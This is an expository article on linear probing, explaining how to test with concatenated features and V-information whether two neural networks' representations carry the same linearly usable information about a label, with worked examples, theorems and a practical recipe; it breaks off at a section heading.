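# Linear probing as a test of whether two learned representations carry the same information

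## What a linear probe reads, and three meanings of "the same information"

Linear probing tests what can easily be predicted from the internal features of a trained neural network. A researcher records the numbers the network computes for each input, then trains a linear classifier to predict a label from them, leaving the network unchanged. Comparing probes of two networks tests whether either has learned something the other lacks.

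Similar accuracy on the training task does not show that two representations carry the same information. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs with different training objectives. Networks trained with softmax cross-entropy, the usual objective for classification, classified 77.0% of the validation images correctly, and networks trained with squared error classified 77.2% correctly. The researchers then fixed the networks and trained linear classifiers on the features from their last internal layer to perform other tasks. In recognising car models, the cross-entropy features gave 60.3% accuracy and the squared-error features 15.3%. In recognising food, the figures were 74.6% and 39.8%.

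The cross-entropy features are clearly better for cars, but they may still lack a feature that the squared-error networks found. Two networks could also score equally on cars while using different features. To settle such a case, we have to decide what "the same information" means and then examine both sets of features together.

### Features, probes and losses

*Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2023) defines a feature as a function that turns an input into one number, and a representation as a set of features. The activation of one unit in a network is a feature, and all the activations in one layer make up a representation. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels of activations.

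Features are frozen when the network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. When Kornblith and colleagues instead fine-tuned the networks, letting all the weights keep learning from the car pictures, the 45-point gap disappeared. The cross-entropy networks reached 91.3% and the squared-error networks 91.4%. Fine-tuning changes the features, so these accuracies show what the networks can do after more training rather than what a linear probe can read from their original features.

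*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name "probe" and the standard recipe, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. If h is the list of features at some layer, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only W and b. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

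Training a probe means minimising a loss. Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label; with base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit for an even guess between two labels and almost zero for a confident correct answer. Squared loss is the squared difference between the probe's output and a target number, and suits numerical labels. For a linear probe both losses are convex, so no local minimum is worse than the best one. We can therefore speak of the lowest loss that any linear probe reaches on a given representation. A probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in its training examples, so researchers report its loss or accuracy on a separate test set.

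A probe's score needs a point of comparison. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and found that its random layers brought the probe's test error down from 8% to 2%. Good probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that training produced the features. In a trained ResNet-50, their probe's error on ImageNet fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Part of that fall may reflect the size of the probe's input, because they averaged each channel over the image and later layers have more channels. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that have 1,024 channels each.

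The score also depends on the task and the data. Evaluation is in-distribution when the probe is tested on the same task and data the network was trained on, and out-of-distribution when either changes. The ImageNet figures above are in-distribution, and the car figures are out-of-distribution. The two kinds of evaluation can rank networks in opposite orders. Zhang and Bottou trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, with and without weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. The network trained with weight decay was more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 94.9% against 91.4%, but a linear probe for the hundred categories of CIFAR-100 reached only 29.2% on its features, against 49.7% on the features of the network trained without weight decay. A claim that two representations carry the same information is therefore incomplete without the task and the data.

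### Three things the phrase can mean

**Shannon information** is the meaning used in information theory. The mutual information between a label Y and a representation Φ is I(Y;Φ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Φ), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | Φ) is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. This definition doesn't limit how much computation it takes to get the label from the features. If two representations can each be computed from the other, however long the computation, they hold the same Shannon information about every label.

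**Usefulness to a simple reader** adds that limit. Suppose the task is to name car models and only linear probes are allowed. Two representations then carry the same information if neither gives a linear probe any help with the task that the other does not already give. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this. One chooses a probe family V, the set of functions the probe may come from. The usable information, or V-information, is how much the lowest achievable cross-entropy drops when the probe receives the features instead of nothing. If V contains every function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, the cross-entropy becomes a squared loss, and V-information becomes the variance that a linear regression explains, the quantity behind R².

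**Similar geometry** means that pictures that lie close together in one representation also lie close together in the other. Measures of geometric similarity, such as CKA, need no labels. Two representations can differ in geometry and still be equally useful to a linear probe. For example, multiplying one feature by a thousand drastically changes the distances between inputs, but the best linear probe does exactly as well as before because dividing the corresponding weight by a thousand cancels the change.

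In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations functionally similar when neither adds usable information about the label to the other. They stress that the result depends on the probe family, so representations that differ under a linear probe may be equal under a more flexible one. The result also depends on the label. They prove that, under Shannon's measure, representations that match on a fine-grained task must match on any coarser version of it. For example, two networks that match on dog breeds would also match on telling dogs from cats, but the reverse need not hold.

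The concatenation test measures usefulness. It trains a linear probe on the concatenated features of two networks, A and B, and checks whether that probe reaches a lower loss than a probe trained on either network's features alone. If the combined probe has a lower loss than the probe on B, then A's features provide information about the label that no linear probe could get from B's features.

### Why Shannon information does not settle the matter

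Shannon's measure is attractively general because it needs no choice of probe. But any one-to-one recoding leaves it unchanged, and recoding is most of what a network does for its user.

Suppose two features are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and a label records whether they agree. The pair determines the label, so it carries the full bit of Shannon information about the label. But no linear probe on the pair can achieve an expected cross-entropy below one bit, which is the loss from giving each label a probability of 1/2. Adding the product of the two features as a third feature lets a linear probe bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, even though the product adds no Shannon information because it can be computed from the pair.

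By the same reasoning, a network's representation can't have more mutual information with a label than the network's input has. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Zhang and Bottou point out that the simplest way to maximise mutual information is to leave the input as it is. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted text. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the two versions hold the same Shannon information about any label, such as the topic, even though the encrypted version is useless to any practical reader.

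Real networks behave this way too. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built image classifiers whose layers run backwards as well as forwards, so that the original image is recoverable from any layer before the final averaging and classification. One of them equalled ResNet-50's error on ImageNet, 24.7%, though with 181 million parameters against 26 million. On a smaller version they trained linear classifiers at successive depths, using 100 of the ImageNet categories, and accuracy rose with depth much as it does in an ordinary ResNet. The full layers all held the same Shannon information about the category. (The classifiers saw averages over the image, as in Alain and Bengio's experiment, so here too the growing number of channels may account for some of the rise.)

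Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives different prompts different internal states with probability one. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state. From the states at one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. The theorem holds at random initialisation as well as after training, so a Shannon-style comparison can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, or between any two trained models that read the same prompts, on any label.

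### The dispute over what probes estimate

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should estimate mutual information. Let T be a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, and R a network's representation of the word. The cross-entropy of any probe equals the true uncertainty H(T | R) plus a nonnegative penalty for the probe's errors. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They concluded that one should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. Others had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes, but Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between the two.

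As its proponents acknowledged, the argument implies that the representations of BERT, a widely used language model, hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, assuming that no two sentences receive the same vectors. Looking for syntax in BERT would then be pointless, since the answer is known in advance.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments fit their theory badly. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and from fastText vectors, which depend only on the word itself. Because BERT's vector determines the word, it cannot hold less information than fastText's. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower or no better. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from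 limited data, and urged the field to define "ease of extraction". That explanation is surely right, but it means that even their strongest probes measured what a particular learner could extract.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the theorem but drew the opposite conclusion, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". Mutual information places no limit on the computation needed to get from the features to the label, so it ignores the computation a network like BERT has already done. They proposed estimating V-information instead, treating the probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Their procedure concatenates a representation with a baseline and measures what the combination adds over the baseline alone. This is the concatenation test with a baseline in place of the second network.

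The original proponents also came to measure usable information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) called the earlier conclusion "rather unintuitive" and proposed a measure that depends on how many examples the probe has seen. Under this measure, processing can add information, and a large representation can even hurt a learner that has very little data. With unlimited data, the measure converges, under suitable conditions, to V-information for the learner's own family of functions. The two camps still disagree about which probe family to use.

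The linear meaning has a decent argument behind it, at least at the end of a network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the features. A classifier's last step is a linear map followed by softmax, so a linear probe on the layer before it measures what that step could use. In earlier layers, other kinds of components receive the features. A probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words, extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical tree of an English sentence, while a more constrained probe extracted 23. A linear probe's poor result on a middle layer may therefore reflect the limits of the probe more than those of the network. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information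 it found, as none of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled the trees.

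## The definition of the test and what follows from it

To turn the test into a definition, Zhang and Bottou start from a probability distribution P over pairs of an input x and a label y. A probe on a representation Φ multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is f(x) = w·Φ(x), where w is the list of weights. (One feature can be the constant 1, which supplies the additive term b in the usual recipe.) The expected loss of the probe is C(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. Here ℓ is a convex loss, such as squared loss or cross-entropy, and E is the average over all the pairs that P can produce. The optimal probe loss is the lowest expected loss that any choice of weights gives:

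C*(Φ) = min over w of E[ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)]

C*(Φ) depends only on the features and the distribution, not on a training set, so an experiment with finite data can only estimate it.

### Three definitions and the concatenation gain

Proposition 1 of the framework is that adding features never raises the optimal loss: C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) ≤ C*(Φ2) for any Φ1 and Φ2. Every probe on Φ2 is also a probe on the concatenation, with zero weight on the features Φ1 adds. The minimum loss on the concatenation therefore cannot be higher than the minimum on Φ2 alone.

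Using "information" to mean linearly exploitable information about y, Zhang and Bottou then define three relations:

- Definition 1: if C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) < C*(Φ2), then Φ1 contains information that Φ2 lacks.
- Definition 2: if C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) = C*(Φ2), then Φ2 contains all the information in Φ1.
- Definition 3: if C*(Φ1) = C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) = C*(Φ2), then Φ1 and Φ2 carry equivalent information.

The concatenation gain, C*(Φ2) − C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2), measures how much information Φ1 adds. Equivalence means a gain of zero in both directions.

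Definition 3 requires more than equal probe scores. Adding Φ1 to Φ2 gives one gain, and adding Φ2 to Φ1 gives another. When we subtract the second gain from the first, the loss on the concatenation cancels, leaving C*(Φ2) − C*(Φ1). Comparing separate probe scores therefore gives only the difference between the gains. If two networks have equal scores, their gains are equal, but both may be large.

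Under squared loss, the gain is zero exactly when every feature in Φ1 has an average product of zero with the errors y − f2(x), where f2 is the best probe on Φ2. If some feature has a nonzero average product with these errors, giving it a small weight of the right sign lowers the loss, so the gain is positive. If every average is zero, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no larger change does either. The same condition holds for cross-entropy, with the error defined as the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.

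### A worked example in squared loss

Let a, b, c and d be independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the optimal squared loss for four comparisons.

| Label y | Φ1 | Φ2 | C*(Φ1) | C*(Φ2) | C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | {a} | {b} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | {a, c} | {a, d} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | {a, c} | {a, d} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | {b} | {a + b} | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

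When the label is a + b, a probe on {a} outputs wa, and its expected loss is E[(a + b − wa)²] = (1 − w)² + 1. The best weight is 1, which leaves a loss of 1, the variance of b. By symmetry, the best probe on {b} also has a loss of 1, while the best probe on both features has a loss of 0. A researcher who compared only the separate losses would see a tie, even though each representation contains the feature that the other lacks.

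The representations {a, c} and {a, d} carry equivalent information for the label a. Both probes put all their weight on a, which already predicts the label perfectly, so neither c nor d can improve the prediction.

The result changes when the label is c. A probe on {a, c} predicts c perfectly, while a probe on {a, d} with weights u and v has an expected loss of 1 + u² + v², which is lowest, at 1, when both weights are zero. Adding {a, c} to {a, d} therefore reduces the loss by 1, but adding {a, d} to {a, c} does not reduce it at all. Because the gain depends on which representation is added to which, a researcher has to measure both gains.

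The last row shows that a feature can be useless on its own but useful when combined with another. Since b is independent of a, a probe on {b} cannot predict a. A probe on {a + b} with weight w has an expected loss of (1 − w)² + w², which reaches its minimum of 1/2 at w = 1/2. With both features, the probe subtracts b from a + b and recovers a exactly. A representation can therefore contain information that a better-scoring one lacks, even if a probe on it does no better than guessing the mean.

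For the same reason, Definition 2 is not transitive. With a still as the label, {c} contains all the information in {b}, because neither has any information about a, and {a + b} contains all the information in {c}. But {a + b} does not contain all the information in {b}. Finding out which of many networks contain the information in which others therefore requires testing every pair.

### The gain in bits: conditional V-information

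If the loss is cross-entropy, C*(Φ) is what Xu and colleagues call V-entropy and write H_V(Y | Φ). V-information is the drop in V-entropy when the probe receives the features.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the theory to several sources of information at once, in order to measure what a network's layers add to its input. Their conditional V-information is

I_V(Φ1→Y | Φ2) = H_V(Y | Φ2) − H_V(Y | Φ1, Φ2)

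If V contains the linear maps followed by softmax, the right-hand side is C*(Φ2) − C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2). The concatenation gain in cross-entropy therefore equals the conditional V-information, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Definition 3 in cross-entropy also matches what Almudévar and Ortega call functional similarity under V.

Xu and colleagues require the set of functions V to allow "optional ignorance", meaning that for any prediction a probe in V can make, V also contains a probe that makes this prediction regardless of the input. They mark a missing input with a special null symbol, which becomes unwieldy with several inputs. Hewitt and colleagues instead replace the missing features with a constant, such as a vector of zeros, and require that the family can disregard any of its inputs. A linear probe can disregard an input by giving it zero weights, so the proof that conditional V-information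 is never negative uses the same argument as Proposition 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier that counts all features equally in its distances cannot disregard any of them, so extra features can make its predictions worse.

Hewitt and colleagues contrast their measure with the older practice of subtracting a baseline's probe score from the representation's. They imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation would score below a baseline that encodes only the word. The subtraction would then give a negative result, even though the representation supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks. The features {b} and {a + b} in the table have this structure. The difference in their scores is −1/2, while the gain from adding b is +1/2.

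Unlike its Shannon counterpart, conditional V-information can be positive even when Φ1 is computed from Φ2, as with the product of two ±1 features. This matters when the two representations come from one network, as in the case Almudévar and Ortega discuss, the input and output of a single layer. In Shannon's sense, the output cannot add information to the input, but the input may add information to the output if the layer discards some. With linear probes the reverse can hold, because the layer may compute a feature that no weighted sum of its inputs can provide.

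### How the verdict depends on the data, the loss and the probes

The table showed that whether {a, c} and {a, d} are equivalent depends on the label. Equivalence also depends on the data. Suppose a describes the shape of an animal and d its background, and that the two always match in the training photographs, so that d = a. The representations {a} and {d} are then equivalent for the label a. In new photographs where the background varies independently, {a} still leaves no loss, but {d} leaves a loss of 1, even if we train a new probe on the new data. Zhang and Bottou stress that equivalence under Definition 3 on the training distribution does not guarantee equivalence on another distribution.

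The choice of loss matters less often, but it can also change the test's result. Suppose a feature s takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 with equal probability, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on s and a constant, trained with cross-entropy, can match these probabilities exactly, so adding the feature s³ does not lower the optimal loss. With squared loss, the same probe has to fit an S-shaped curve with a straight line, so adding s³ lowers the optimal loss by about 0.003.

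A more flexible probe family can remove differences between representations or create new ones. Let a and b be the two ±1 features again, with their product as the label. With linear probes, {a}, {b} and {a, b} all leave one bit of loss, so {a} and {b} count as equivalent. If the probes can also multiply features, {a} and {b} still leave one bit each, but {a, b} leaves none, so {a} and {b} are no longer equivalent. The linear result was correct but uninformative, because neither representation contained anything that a linear probe could use to predict the label. A report of equivalence should therefore include the losses and the loss without any features.

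### Theorem 2: averaging equivalent probes gains nothing

An ensemble combines several trained models, for example by averaging their outputs. Theorem 2 concerns the average of two linear probes. If Φ1 and Φ2 carry equivalent information, and f1 and f2 are their best probes, then λf1 + (1 − λ)f2 has the same expected loss as f1 and f2, for every λ between 0 and 1. The proof takes four steps:

1. Both f1 and f2 are probes on Φ1 ∪ Φ2, with weight zero on the features they do not use.
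2. By equivalence, both reach C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2), the lowest loss of any probe on the concatenation.
3. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the averaged probe is at most the average of the two losses, which is C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2).
4. The averaged probe is also a linear probe on the concatenation, so its loss cannot be below C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2).

With squared loss or cross-entropy, the best probes on equivalent representations also make the same predictions, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The proof follows the same steps and uses the strict convexity of these losses in the predictions. If f1 and f2 predicted differently on a set of inputs with positive probability, their average would have a strictly lower loss than C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2), which is impossible.

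Conversely, if the best probes f1 on Φ1 and f2 on Φ2 make the same predictions, the representations are equivalent. The two probes then also make the same errors. These errors have a zero average product with every feature in Φ1, because f1 is optimal, and with every feature in Φ2, because f2 is optimal. By the condition given earlier, no feature in either representation can improve the prediction. Unlike the relation in Definition 2, equivalence is transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C.

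This says plainly what the test compares: the best predictions of one label that each representation allows. It also extends Theorem 2 from loss to accuracy, since averaging identical predictions changes neither. (The argument assumes that a best probe exists. If a linear probe can separate the labels perfectly, cross-entropy only approaches zero as the weights grow, and no finite weights reach it.)

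If an ensemble that averages two probes has a lower loss than either probe, the theorem implies that either the representations are not equivalent or at least one probe was not the best for its features. We cannot tell which from the ensemble alone.

### Theorem 3: ideal training gives equivalent representations

Training a network selects the features as well as the final weights. Zhang and Bottou idealise this as minimising C*(Φ) over all representations Φ, with no limit on the number or kind of features. Theorem 3 states that any two solutions, Φ1 and Φ2, carry equivalent information.

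By Proposition 1, C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) ≤ C*(Φ1). But the concatenation is one of the representations we are minimising over, and Φ1 is a solution, so C*(Φ1) ≤ C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2). The two losses are therefore equal, and the same argument applies to Φ2.

The result depends on allowing the concatenation as a candidate. Suppose instead that the label is a + b and that a network can compute either a or b, but not both and not their sum. Then {a} and {b} are both optimal, with a loss of 1 each, and each contains information that the other lacks.

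In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) call a representation V-sufficient if it has as much V-information about the label as any representation can have. They prove that a representation is V-sufficient exactly when some probe in V reaches the lowest loss that any representation permits. Under cross-entropy loss, the solutions in Theorem 3 are the V-sufficient representations for linear V.

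V-sufficiency guarantees that a good probe exists, but not that training on a finite sample will find it. Dubois and colleagues trained a network on 200 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then found a classifier on its features that did well on the training examples and badly on new ones. They propose a further requirement, V-minimality, which roughly means that no probe in V can tell apart two examples with the same label. Two solutions of the idealised problem can be equivalent under Definition 3 even if only one of them is V-minimal.

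Theorem 3 also does not determine whether a representation keeps information that is unnecessary for predicting the training label. For the label a, the representations {a}, {a, c} and {a, d} are all solutions, but they differ in how well they predict the label c. Zhang and Bottou suggest that training tends to discard redundant features. A feature is redundant if the rest of the representation contains all its information, in the sense of Definition 2. Removing it does not hurt performance on the training task, and weight decay encourages its removal. This would explain why, in their CIFAR experiment, weight decay improved accuracy on the training task but harmed transfer to another.

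### Near-optimal networks can still differ

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each label by the dot product of the label's vector and the input's features. Many classifiers and language models have this form. Such a model meets a condition called diversity if both its features and its label vectors vary in every direction of the feature space. If two models meet this condition and assign exactly the same probabilities to every label on every input, an invertible linear map turns the features of one into those of the other. Their features would then be equivalent for linear probing of any label, not just the training label.

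The diversity condition rules out features that a classifier does not use. For example, a classifier for the label a that has the features a and c puts no weight on c, so its label vectors do not vary along c and it fails the condition. Language models meet the condition more easily because they have so many labels. GPT-2's labels are about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), far more than it has features.

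However, the result does not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing two models. In the first, the inputs form clusters, and each cluster lies closest to the vector of its correct label. The second rearranges the label vectors and moves the clusters with them. As the label vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the correct labels, and the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. But the clusters keep their different arrangements, and for some rearrangements no linear map takes one to the other. Two networks can therefore both come as close as we like to zero loss on the training label while their features remain far from linearly related.

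Nielsen and colleagues also found marked differences of this kind between networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the construction may exaggerate how much the representations of large networks differ.

### Where real training departs from the theorems

Theorem 3 assumes that training minimises the expected loss over the whole distribution, that the network is large enough to represent every useful feature, and that the optimiser finds a global minimum. Real training uses a finite data set and a finite network, usually with no guarantee that the optimiser will find a global minimum. Zhang and Bottou accept that separately trained networks only tend towards carrying equivalent information.

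The gap is easy to see on small data sets. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 from different random starting points. Each copy classified about 100% of its training images correctly. On new images, the copies had an average accuracy of 71.66%, and an ensemble that averaged their outputs reached 76.85%. If the copies had equivalent representations and optimal final layers, the ensemble could not have produced this gain.

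Limited capacity does not explain why a single network is less accurate than the ensemble. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten networks as one large model with the same capacity as the ensemble, and it reached only 68.88% accuracy, less than a single network trained alone. When they trained one ordinary ResNet-34 to imitate the ensemble's outputs, it reached 73.74%, so a single network could hold more useful information than normal training had given it.

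Their explanation is that images often show several features, each enough to identify most examples of a class, and that a single network tends to learn only some of them. For artificial data with this "multi-view" structure, they prove that a simple two-layer network reaches zero training error but has a test error about fifty times that of an ensemble. The proof covers a much simpler case than ResNet-34, but it shows how networks can all fit the training set and still carry different information about the training label.

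Language models show the same effect when data are scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited training to 200 million tokens and compared two ways of using unlimited computing power. The fitted loss curve levelled off at 3.43 when a single model was made larger, and at 3.34 when more separately trained models of 300 million parameters were added to an ensemble. An ensemble of three such models already had a loss below 3.43. The ensembles averaged the models' logits, the scores computed before softmax, as in Theorem 2.

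They then tuned the members to improve the ensemble, and the limit fell to 3.27. The best members for a large ensemble trained for more passes over the data and with less weight decay than the best single model, which suggests that they fitted the training set more closely. Members further from the optimum of expected loss can apparently complement each other better.

With more data and larger models, the conditions of Theorem 3 should come closer to holding. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how quickly this happens in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Their "spread" is the average loss of an ensemble's members minus the loss of the ensemble. With averaged logits, this is the quantity that is zero in Theorem 2. If each model's output layer is the best linear probe on its last internal layer, the spread is also a lower bound on the average concatenation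 gain, because averaging the logits is one possible linear probe on the concatenated features.

Among models that differed only in their random seed, the spread fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in size removes only 17% to 37% of the spread. If this trend continues, halving the spread would take a model between about 30 and several thousand times as large. More training data made little difference beyond a moderate amount, at least in the small character-level models where Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could test this cleanly. The part of the avoidable loss that ensembles did not recover fell faster with size, so the models' disagreements made up a growing share of the remaining avoidable loss.

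## How to run the test

The concatenation test compares three linear probes for the same label: one on Φ1, one on Φ2 and one on both together. Training the probes usually takes little compute, because the networks stay frozen and each input has to pass through them only once. Most of the choices that affect what the result means are made before training, in the data and features, or afterward, in the controls.

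### Choose the label and the data

The label and the data should match the claim. If the claim is that two networks learned the same things about their training task, the probe should use the training label and new examples from the training distribution. If the claim is that they are equally useful for other tasks, the probe should use labels and data from those tasks, preferably several labels and datasets.

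The probes should be trained and tested on separate sets of examples, neither of which was used to train the networks. If a network classifies its training images almost perfectly, its features also separate those images almost perfectly, so a probe trained on them may learn little about which features are reliable on other images. Anyone who controls the networks' training can set aside some data for the probes.

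Related examples have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of language models that take audio input, put 60% of its clips in the training set, 20% in validation and 20% in test, with no speaker, music track or original recording in more than one set. It split the clips before joining pairs of them into longer examples. If the same speaker appeared in both the training and test sets, a probe for spoken words could score higher by recognising the voice, and a network that encodes voices would seem to add information about the words.

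The label must also leave room to improve on the score that simple inputs already allow. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls that score the floor, the best score that the full input allows the ceiling, and the difference between them the headroom. On two sets of statements comparing numbers, a classifier that saw only short sequences of characters and words could tell true from false with 97% to 99% accuracy. Two networks could easily get the same score on such data, whatever else they had learned.

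In the concatenation test, Φ2 takes the place of the simple inputs. The gain from adding Φ1 cannot exceed the gap between C*(Φ2) and the lowest loss that any predictor can reach from the input, so gains on different data sets are not directly comparable. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then measured how much the transformers' features added to a linear prediction of the studies' combined precision from the reported variances. The features raised R² by 0.58 on ordinary data and by 0.31 on shifted data, but the most that a linear prediction from the full input could add also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. Garg divided each gain by this maximum and found that the features recovered about 95% of it in both cases, so the smaller gain on shifted data did not indicate a worse representation.

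Garg recommends stating the target and the baseline before looking at any probe scores. This is good advice for the concatenation test too, because it is easy to find one label among dozens that gives the desired answer.

### Extract the features

Each row of the joined data must hold the features that both networks compute for the same input. The networks can keep their own preprocessing, such as the image size each expects, but random cropping can give them different parts of the image. If one network receives the left half of a photograph and the other the right half, the joined features cover more of the photograph than either network's features alone, and any gain from joining them may come only from this extra coverage. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) avoided this problem in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, a comparison of 82 image models, by training their probes without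 random changes to the images.

Transformers compute a vector for every token, which may be a piece of a word or a patch of an image. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) averaged these vectors when the labels described the whole input, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. Two language models may split the same word into different pieces. For labels that describe single words, Hewitt and colleagues averaged the vectors of each word's pieces, which gives one vector per word in any model.

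The next choice is which layer to probe. Zhang and Bottou use the layer just before the final classifier, as do Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. This is a natural choice for image classifiers because their last step is also linear.

For models meant to serve many tasks, the last layer is often not the best one. Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 probes at eight places in the blocks of 15 vision models and 9 language models, and compared them with probes on the output of the last block. In the language models, they got better results about 60% of the way through, at the normalised input to the block's feedforward part. Reading this one place raised accuracy in 78% of 216 comparisons, by 2.4 percentage points on average. In the vision models, the activations inside the last block's feedforward part gave higher accuracy in 64% of 270 comparisons. (These activations generally outnumber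 the block's outputs, so part of their advantage may come from the larger probe.)

A gain shows only that the chosen layer of the second network lacks something, which a linear probe might still find a few layers earlier. A claim about the whole network requires repeating the test with several of its layers or joining those layers into one block. The experimenter should choose layers on validation data, with the same effort for both networks. Odonnat and colleagues picked their best locations by test accuracy, so they call the gains there "oracle" gains. These gains are upper bounds on what someone who has to choose locations in advance could get.

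### Normalise each block

The weights can cancel any difference in scale, but scale still matters when training penalises large weights. If the features in Φ1 are a thousand times smaller than those in Φ2, the probe needs weights a thousand times larger to use them, and a penalty on squared weights is then a million times larger. The joint probe may therefore make almost no use of Φ1, and the gain will be near zero even if Φ1 carries information that Φ2 lacks.

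The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) computed both numbers from the training examples alone, which keeps the evaluation data out of the probe. In their transfer experiments, Zhang and Bottou instead put a batch normalisation layer before the probe, which made the other training settings easier to tune. This layer standardises each feature over the current batch during training but uses a fixed mean and standard deviation at test time, so the finished probe is still linear.

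Dividing each input's feature vector by its own length is a nonlinear operation. It discards the length, so if the length helps predict the label, the test no longer compares the original representations.

### Train and tune the three probes

Cross-entropy loss suits class labels, and squared loss suits numerical ones. Hewitt and colleagues put zeros in place of missing features, but they note that with linear probes, training on the baseline alone works too. Even with the zeros, the joint probe has more weights that can help fit the data, so the comparison is still not fair in size.

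The loss is convex, so the choice of optimiser should not matter if every probe trains until its loss stops falling. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used L-BFGS, which suits convex problems of moderate size. Hewitt and colleagues used Adam, which updates the weights after each small batch, and halved the learning rate whenever a pass through the data did not improve on the lowest validation loss so far. The joint probe has the most weights and may need the most steps, so stopping all three probes at the same step can hide a gain.

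One safeguard, suggested by the proof of Proposition 1, is to start the joint probe from the finished weights for Φ2, with zeros on Φ1, so that its loss begins at the level the Φ2 probe reached. Another option is to start from the average of the separate probes, as Zhang and Bottou did in a related experiment. They joined the classifiers of several fine-tuned networks and divided the weights by the number of networks. The joint classifier then needed only one more pass through the data.

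The strength of the weight penalty should be tuned separately for each probe on validation data, because the best strength depends on the number of features and how much they overlap. If all three probes use a strength tuned for Φ2 alone, the joint probe can perform worse than it should, which hides a gain. A strength tuned for the joint probe can exaggerate the gain by making the other two probes perform worse. Zhang and Bottou tried six strengths between 0.0001 and 0.05 for their CIFAR probes, and the grammaticality study used eight between 1/4 and 32 for a ridge regression. The same list of strengths should be tried for all three probes, and the list should be extended if the best value for any probe is at either end.

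### Compare losses first, then accuracies

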